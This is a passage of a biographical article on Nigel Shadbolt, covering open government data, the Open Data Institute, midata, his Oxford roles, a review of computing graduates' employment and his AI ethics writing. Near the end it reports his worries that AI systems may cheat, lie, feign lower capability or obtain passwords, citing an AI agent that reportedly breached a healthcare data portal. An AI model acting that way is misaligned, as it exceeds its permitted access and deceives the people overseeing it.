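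The loss of licensing income was a harder objection to overcome. Ordnance Survey earned the government tens of millions of pounds by licensing its maps, and it had a reputation for threatening legal action against bodies whose data contained parts of them. Developers kept telling Shadbolt and Berners-Lee that 80% of useful data depended on information Ordnance Survey owned. The two men wrote to Brown, who was willing to release the maps if they could convince the Treasury. A 2007 economic report led by Rufus Pollock, a Cambridge academic, helped their case by arguing that free map data would bring substantial economic gains. Liam Byrne, the minister in charge of public spending, decided that the Treasury would provide about £20 million to replace the lost income. Ordnance Survey made some of its maps free in April 2010.

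Royal Mail resisted opening its Postcode Address File, arguing that the fees it charged paid for maintaining the file. The file left public ownership when the company was privatised in 2013.

The Southampton team soon found how much combining government data depended on geography. *Linked Open Government Data* (Shadbolt, O'Hara and colleagues, 2012) described an application that joined six datasets, covering Parliament, individual MPs, crime, deaths, health and maps, so that a user could pick an area and see them all together. To work out which constituency an NHS body belonged to, the researchers had to get its coordinates from Google Maps and match names against Ordnance Survey's list by hand. Constituency boundaries also change, and Ordnance Survey kept only the latest ones. Of the six datasets, only Ordnance Survey's was already in linked form, although the public data principles had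 promised that every raw dataset would be. Most government data still came as spreadsheets.

### The Transparency Board and midata

The project survived the change of government in May 2010. That year Shadbolt joined the new Public Sector Transparency Board, which oversaw open data releases across the public sector. The Cabinet Office's *Tell us which datasets you want released* records that, after one of the board's meetings, Francis Maude, the responsible minister, invited the public to nominate datasets for release. Shadbolt also discussed with Maude how to amend the Freedom of Information Act to give public bodies a clearer duty to publish. But in November 2013 another minister, Nick Hurd, told the Public Administration Committee that the government still heard "lots of excuses" for withholding data.

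In 2011 Shadbolt became chair of midata, a government programme to give consumers access to the data that companies hold about them. Customers would be able to pass on their own records, but nobody proposed to make the data open, because it was personal.

Data on their own electricity use could help customers choose a tariff. Suppose one tariff costs £180 a year plus 20p a unit, and another costs £60 a year plus 26p a unit. The second is cheaper only for households that use fewer than 2,000 units a year, so customers need to know their consumption to choose between them. If the data were in a standard format, a comparison site could do the calculation automatically. Shadbolt also hoped that customers with similar habits would join together to negotiate a better price.

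Shadbolt said in 2017 that midata had started but was "very much unfinished business". He wanted a government to extend the principle from consumers to citizens, so that people could actively decide where their information went. He thought the idea's time was still to come.

### The case for an institute

In March 2010 Brown pledged £30 million for an Institute of Web Science led by Shadbolt and Berners-Lee, but the coalition scrapped it on taking office, according to Information Age's *Opening the linked web*. In the Autumn Statement of November 2011, the Chancellor instead offered £10 million for an Open Data Institute (ODI), spread evenly over five years. The Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic investor, added about $4.85 million. The ODI launched in December 2012 as a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders, so it puts any surplus back into its work.

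Shadbolt told the Public Administration Committee in 2013 that Britain had published difficult data on a large scale, but that "publish it and they will come" was not quite enough. He believed the supply of good data would flourish only if businesses and public bodies depended on it. A company that sells a travel app, for example, will complain when a bus timetable is wrong, which gives the publisher a reason to fix it. Ministers still tended to measure progress by the number of datasets published. In its *Government Response to Shakespeare Review of Public Sector Information*, the UK government celebrated the 386 datasets that departments had added to data.gov.uk in one month.

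The ODI set out to build demand by training people, advising governments and companies, and supporting start-ups. It also wrote software that checks data files for errors, and licensed other organisations to run local branches. By 2015 it was earning about half its income. About 30 start-ups had joined its programme, and together they had 185 employees and over £10 million in contracts and investment. That total matches the public grant, but it includes investment as well as earnings, and some of the companies might have managed without the ODI.

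### Testing the promised benefits

Shadbolt and his allies argued that open data would make government more accountable, improve public services and create economic value. The accountability claim is difficult to judge from official totals. In October 2015 Matt Hancock, then the minister responsible, told Parliament that the Cabinet Office had opened up 20,000 datasets in five years. In *Has Cabinet Office really opened up 20,000 Government datasets over the past five years?*, Boswarva (2015) checked this against the catalogue, which listed 20,769 datasets, 14,992 of them open. Five years earlier it had listed 4,247, all of them open. The number of open datasets had risen by 10,745, a little over half of what Hancock had claimed.

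It was also unclear who was meant to use the data to hold anyone to account. Two academics, Helen Margetts and Ben Worthy, gave evidence to MPs in October 2013, and the UK Parliament transcript includes an account of interviews with local government. Councils found that ministers kept shifting between economic, political and social aims, and they were not sure whom the data was meant to reach. Some uses were promising. Isabell Long, aged 16, devised a website that ranked government departments by energy consumption. Such a comparison can embarrass a department into saving energy, though it is unclear whether any did.

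The evidence for better services is more concrete. Prospect noted that hospital death rates fell after league tables of heart-disease survival appeared in Britain, and that food poisoning fell after hygiene ratings appeared in American restaurant windows. Neither example proves that publishing the data helped, since death rates may have been falling already. Both schemes also gave people a finished rating for a named hospital or restaurant, whereas data.gov.uk mostly offers files that someone else has to turn into something useful. The cycling map shows that volunteers will sometimes do this very quickly, but it is harder to know how often they do it or who keeps the result up to date.

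When the government decided to fund the ODI, the economic argument for open data had the least evidence behind it. Pollock's report was a forecast. During the coalition government, Information Age found that conventional businesses did not yet have a compelling application for the data, and that enthusiasts working on their own initiative did much of the development. In 2012, after ministers had committed the £10 million, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee noted that the ODI would help assess what benefits free data could bring, an odd role for an organisation whose own future depended on finding some.

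### From open data to trust in data

The ODI now works on more than open data. It describes itself as a company that promotes trust in data, whether open, shared or closed. *The ODI five year strategy 2023–2028* (2023) includes plans to improve data literacy and responsible use. The wider remit makes sense, because much of the most valuable data concerns people's health, money or movements and could never be open. In banking, for example, the ODI worked with industry and government on a framework for customers to share their transaction records safely with other firms. Midata had tried to do something very similar for shoppers and households.

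The ODI has also become the steward of Solid, Berners-Lee's system for personal data stores. Under midata, a company would have kept a customer's data and handed over a copy, whereas Solid lets people keep the data in a store they control and decide which applications may read it. This gives them more power, but, as with the Semantic Web, companies that profit from holding data have little reason to change how they work.

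Shadbolt was the ODI's chairman in 2017 and is now its Executive Chair. The ODI advertised his November 2026 webinar as a discussion of the critical issues in data and AI. June Brawner, the ODI's head of research, was due to chair it. She is an anthropologist who studies what metrics and classification systems leave out, and how those omissions affect decisions in science, policy and public life.

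## Oxford: Jesus College, AI and its ethics, and honours

Shadbolt was chairing the ODI when he became Principal of Jesus College, Oxford, on 1 August 2015. He told Archives of IT that the job had not been on his "bucket list" until someone phoned and asked him to consider applying. The amount of AI research across Oxford attracted him, in engineering, medicine and the Oxford Internet Institute as well as in computer science. He also took a research professorship in the Department of Computer Science, and he remained Principal until 31 July 2026.

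### Running a college

Oxford's colleges govern themselves. A college picks its own undergraduates, houses them and teaches them in small groups, while the university sets the exams, awards the degrees and runs the laboratories. The head, whose title at Jesus is Principal, chairs the governing body of fellows, represents the college and raises money. The fellows choose the head and vote on important decisions, so a Principal leads mostly by persuasion and shares the credit with them.

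In 2017 Shadbolt said he wanted an Oxford education to be open to anyone with the talent, whatever their means. He pointed out that Jesus College had been among the first men's colleges to admit women, in 1974. He also wanted to show that computing could help people who study history, English or modern languages, and the college was planning a digital hub for that purpose on a new part of its site.

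The college did build the hub, and Shadbolt spoke there in November 2024. Oxford Martin School's *Book talk* (2024), which lists the event, gives the hub's full name as the Cheng Kar Shun Digital Hub. Jesus College, Oxford's *Support Progress*, a fundraising page, says that the college introduced computer science as a subject in 2015 and attributes this to having a computer scientist as Principal. But Shadbolt arrived in August, and Oxford normally chooses its October entrants the previous winter. If the first students came that autumn, the college had probably decided to take them before he started.

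Whether he achieved his aim on access is harder to judge. The college describes a growing online presence for reaching possible applicants, but that isn't evidence that more students from poorer families got in. Only admissions figures from before and after 2015 could show whether they did, and even then it would be difficult to separate his influence from changes across the university.

The fellows chose Lindsay Skoll, a diplomat, to succeed Shadbolt from 1 August 2026. She is the first woman to hold the post in the college's 454-year history, according to the University of Oxford's *Jesus College, Oxford announces the appointment of a new Principal* (2025). She had been ambassador to Austria since 2021 and earlier served in Moscow and North Korea.

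### The puzzle of the unemployed computing graduates

During his first year at Jesus, Shadbolt led a government review of why graduates in his own subject, computing, were more likely to be out of work than graduates in other sciences. This was despite a forecast that Britain would need 518,000 more people in the most skilled digital jobs by 2022, three times the number of computing graduates produced in the previous ten years.

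Shadbolt published his findings in the *Shadbolt Review of Computer Sciences Degree Accreditation and Graduate Employability* (2016). Six months after leaving university, 11.7% of computing graduates were unemployed, compared with 8.4% in other science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) subjects. A government news release, *Experts call for employers and universities to do more* (2016), gives 8.6% for STEM, perhaps because its average includes computing. The rate for computing had fallen from around 18% in 2008–09, but it still ranged from almost zero at some universities to about one in four at others.

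The most striking figures were for sandwich courses, in which students spend a year working for an employer. Only 6% of their graduates were unemployed, compared with 15% of those from other courses. Another 6% were in jobs that didn't need a degree, compared with 25%. Sandwich graduates were twice as likely to earn more than £20,000.

The figures alone don't show that a year's work more than halves a student's risk of unemployment. In an invented example, two universities each have 100 computing graduates. At the first, 5% end up unemployed whichever course they took, and 80 took a sandwich course. At the second, 20% end up unemployed whichever course they took, and only 10 took a sandwich course. Across both universities, 6 of the 90 sandwich graduates are unemployed (about 7%), compared with 19 of the 110 others (about 17%). That gap is as large as the real one, even though the placements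 in the example made no difference.

The review contains evidence of something like this. Unemployment was highest at a few universities with the lowest entry grades, which also offered the fewest sandwich courses. Graduates of four-year integrated master's degrees did about as well as sandwich students, and most of those degrees were at universities with the highest entry grades. Work experience probably helps, since employers repeatedly said they wanted it, but the review's figures overstate how much a placement would help a typical student.

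Employers who called work experience "critical" were only slightly more likely to offer placements than those who didn't value it at all. Employers disagreed about what universities should teach. Some wanted graduates trained in the latest tools, but the balance of evidence favoured teaching fundamental principles that would outlast those tools. A year later, Shadbolt also advised people entering the industry to favour fundamental principles over the latest tools.

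Only 13% of computing students were women, compared with 32% across STEM, and Shadbolt was still calling this a serious concern in 2017. Computing courses did better at recruiting students from ethnic minorities, but 31% of their black and minority ethnic graduates were in work that didn't require a degree, compared with 17% of their white graduates. The gap was much smaller across STEM, where the figures were 27% and 24%.

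Shadbolt made ten recommendations, starting with better data on what employers wanted and what graduates went on to do. Others dealt with accreditation, in which a professional body certifies that a degree meets its standards. Students and employers barely understood it, and universities found it a burden, so he proposed a lighter system that paid more attention to whether graduates found work. The British Computer Society (BCS), which accredits many of these degrees, later set up a project to check what had changed since 2016, National Technology News reported in *BCS launches review of computer science degree accreditation*.

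### Jobs, theories and rules: his views in 2017

In an October 2017 interview with Archives of IT, before systems like ChatGPT appeared, Shadbolt said he expected automation to move jobs around more than abolish them. He said self-service pumps had replaced thousands of petrol-station attendants, many of whom had moved to the tills. He accepted that some occupations would shrink substantially, but thought people would still want human company and care, and that new professions would appear. One he suggested was an "algorithmic accountant", who would check whether a dataset was a fair sample and whether a program's decisions were equitable.

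The petrol pump is a rather comforting example because a pump can do only one thing, so an attendant who moves to the till is safe from it. A general-purpose AI system may be able to learn the new job too, so it matters a great deal whether people will pay for a human when a machine can do the work. Shadbolt thought they would, at least in some services, and said it would be interesting to see how things looked in ten years.

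He also said that nobody had any idea what a general theory of AI would look like, and that people were not going to wake up the next day and find themselves irrelevant. Researchers still lack such a theory, but they have built language models that can converse, write programs and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The lack of a theory was therefore a poor guide to how fast the technology would advance. Shadbolt knew that progress could surprise him. An early commercial version of automatic real-time translation had come out around the week of the interview, a few years after he had discussed the possibility with a newspaper.

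His third point, which he traced to Mary Midgley's teaching, was that people should work out the ethics before the problems arrive. He said some of the best legislation came from people who had thought about where they might end up and agreed rules in time. He suggested treaties in which states would agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's civilian infrastructure. In an undated interview with Vikas Shah, *I remain a technical optimist*, he said that "the problem is not artificial intelligence, it's natural stupidity". He also made the same comparison with arms control there, arguing that treaties and pressure had prevented the worst uses of chemical, biological and nuclear science.

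Arms control is an imperfect model for this, as Shadbolt partly recognised. Inspectors can look for a uranium plant, but software is easy to copy, and in 2017 he warned that very small groups could obtain it.

### Judging machines as if they were people

Shadbolt wrote two books on these questions with Roger Hampson. *The Digital Ape* (2018) asks what it is like to be human in the twenty-first century, surrounded by smart machines. *As If Human* (Shadbolt and Hampson, 2024) is about ethics, and by then there were many actual harms to discuss. A chess-playing robot had broken an opponent's hand, self-driving cars had killed people, and programs that advised on prison sentences had reproduced human prejudices.

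The central proposal is that we should judge what machines do morally as if people had done it. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics As If Human*, a review from the University of Texas, gives enough of the reasoning to set it out in steps:

1. AI systems are not people. They are machines made of wire and silicon, however readily we talk to them as friends.
2. They have a growing influence on people's lives, including on how long someone spends in prison or whether parents keep their children.
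3. People conceive, design, build and sell these systems.
4. Someone must therefore be accountable for what the systems do.
5. The way to keep people answerable is to judge what the algorithms produce "as if they embodied moral agency".

Suppose a program recommends 12 months in prison for one defendant and 18 for another with an identical record, because the second lives in a poorer postcode. We would call a judge who did this unjust. On Shadbolt and Hampson's view, we should call the program's recommendation unjust for the same reason, even though the program intended nothing. An engineer can't dismiss the complaint by saying the software worked as designed.

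The weak point is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. People also design and build bridges, and when one collapses we blame the engineers without pretending that the bridge did wrong. The best reply is probably that we have no moral standards for what a bridge does, whereas a sentencing program does part of a judge's job, so we can apply the standards we use for judges. "As if" is therefore a good way to decide whether an output is acceptable, but it helps less in deciding who is responsible for it, since the programmer, the company and the court that bought the software may all blame one another or the machine. Shadbolt and Hampson do say that data professionals have a special obligation, and compare them with doctors, who must keep up to date and consider all the facts about a patient.

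Ethics Unwrapped is sympathetic to the book but raises an objection others have made to this way of thinking. A sufficiently wise AI might work out better ethical standards than ours, so holding it to human ones would be a mistake. Shadbolt and Hampson compare this with the question of whether machines will ever be conscious. Their answer is "not yet. And if ever, a long time from now."

This is a forecast, so it is only as reliable as their view of the technology. Ethics Unwrapped calls them "AI Doubters", unsure whether artificial general intelligence would ever arrive and certain that machines would not match human thinking soon. That certainty now looks mistaken. Their remark that "Human values are what protect us from machines, however smart" suggests a stronger reply. If a machine proposed a new morality, people would still have to decide whether to accept it, and they could only do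 so using values they already had.

The book ends with seven "proverbs" for citizens. One is that "A thing should say what it is and be what it says", which would rule out a chatbot that pretends to be a person. Others say that people have a right to be judged by humans if they wish, and that vested interests must not decide humanity's future in private.

Another proverb is that AI should be transparent and accountable to humans. This is more than we usually get from people. Even good experts often can't explain their decisions, as Shadbolt knew from his time at Nottingham. If we judged a medical program as we judge an experienced doctor, we might accept a good record and a plausible explanation. There are reasons to expect more from a machine, since the same flaw can affect everyone who uses it, but those reasons depend on the machine being unlike a person.

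### Oxford's AI research and advice to government

The University of Oxford asked Shadbolt to lead the creation of the Oxford Institute of Ethics in AI, according to his profile there. He is now a Distinguished Senior Scientist at the institute. In November 2025 he also became Chair of AI@Oxford Research, which has a wider remit.

The University of Oxford gave the initiative four tasks: to map and coordinate AI research across its divisions, promote Oxford's expertise to outside partners and policymakers, prepare large funding bids, and support a shared website about the university's AI work. The divisions fund the initiative jointly, with help from the university's John Fell Fund. The research it covers includes drug discovery, brain scans of newborns, and the use of AI to analyse evidence of human rights abuses.

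Shadbolt told the student newspaper Cherwell, in *Sir Nigel Shadbolt appointed Chair of AI@Oxford*, that he would start by building partnerships with government, industry and civil society. In the long run, he wanted the different parts of Oxford's AI work to achieve more together than they could separately. The job is largely promotion and fundraising, which is in some tension with his writing on ethics, because attracting investment in AI gives him a reason to stay on good terms with companies whose products he may need to criticise. Oxford had recently given all its staff and students free access to ChatGPT-5.

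He also joined the government's Council for Science and Technology in 2025. The ODI says the council deals with strategic questions that cut across government departments. AI is one example, since it affects schools, hospitals, defence and employment. The council can only advise, so his influence there depends on whether ministers act on its advice.

### Risk and regulation in 2026

When he took the Oxford post in 2025, Shadbolt spoke about creating and applying AI responsibly but did not say what rules he wanted. He was more specific in an interview at a conference in the Netherlands on 7 October 2026. Shao (2026) reported the interview for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*.

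Shadbolt named three worries about AI. People may misuse it for fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons, drawing on the same abilities that help scientists find new drugs. AI systems may pursue their assigned goals in unexpected ways, such as by cheating or obtaining passwords. Advanced systems may also eventually become difficult to control. As an example of the second worry, Shao cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly breached a data portal linked to Australia's public healthcare system in June 2026.

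He said he was not primarily focused on existential risk from a hypothetical superintelligence, but he wanted researchers to keep studying recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever more capable successors. It would be wrong to call him dismissive, because biological weapons and loss of control could both be catastrophic. He has taken no clear public position on whether companies should slow down to avoid a catastrophe, or on how likely one is, and his remarks are compatible with thinking it unlikely or quite probable.

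Shadbolt regards laws and technical safeguards as necessary but possibly insufficient, and wants developers to build values into AI systems as well. "We would like them to embody the best of us," he said. But a system may learn to describe good values without acting on them, and Shadbolt acknowledged the problem of how to be confident that nobody can persuade a model to cheat, lie or pretend to be less capable than it is.

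Shadbolt also hopes that societies can agree on a common set of values for AI, and sees parallels between some Western ethical principles and Confucian thought. He may be right at a general level, since few governments would object to honesty or respect, but disagreements start when values conflict. Two countries can both value privacy and public safety and still disagree about whether the police should read private messages, and how a model should answer a police request depends on which value comes first. Xinhua had its own reasons to emphasise common ground between China and the West, and Shao paraphrases the call for more international cooperation instead of quoting it, but the call fits with the treaties Shadbolt was suggesting in 2017.

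### Honours

Shadbolt was president of the BCS in its fiftieth year, when universities were struggling to recruit computing students, and he spent much of his term trying to persuade people that the subject was not just for "geeks in basements". He has also done a good deal of committee work, including on education, for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The Royal Society's *Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt Kt FREng FRS* confirms his election in 2017. The dates for the BCS, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the knighthood come from Archives of IT. The evidence for his honorary doctorate from Nottingham is weaker than for the other honours.

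| Year | Body | Honour | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Royal Academy of Engineering | Fellow | Distinction in engineering |
| 2006–07 | British Computer Society | President | Leadership of the professional body |
| 2011 | University of Nottingham | Honorary doctorate (unconfirmed) | — |
| 2013 | The Crown | Knighthood | Services to science and engineering |
| 2017 | Royal Society | Fellow | Research on intelligent behaviour in humans and machines; work on open data |
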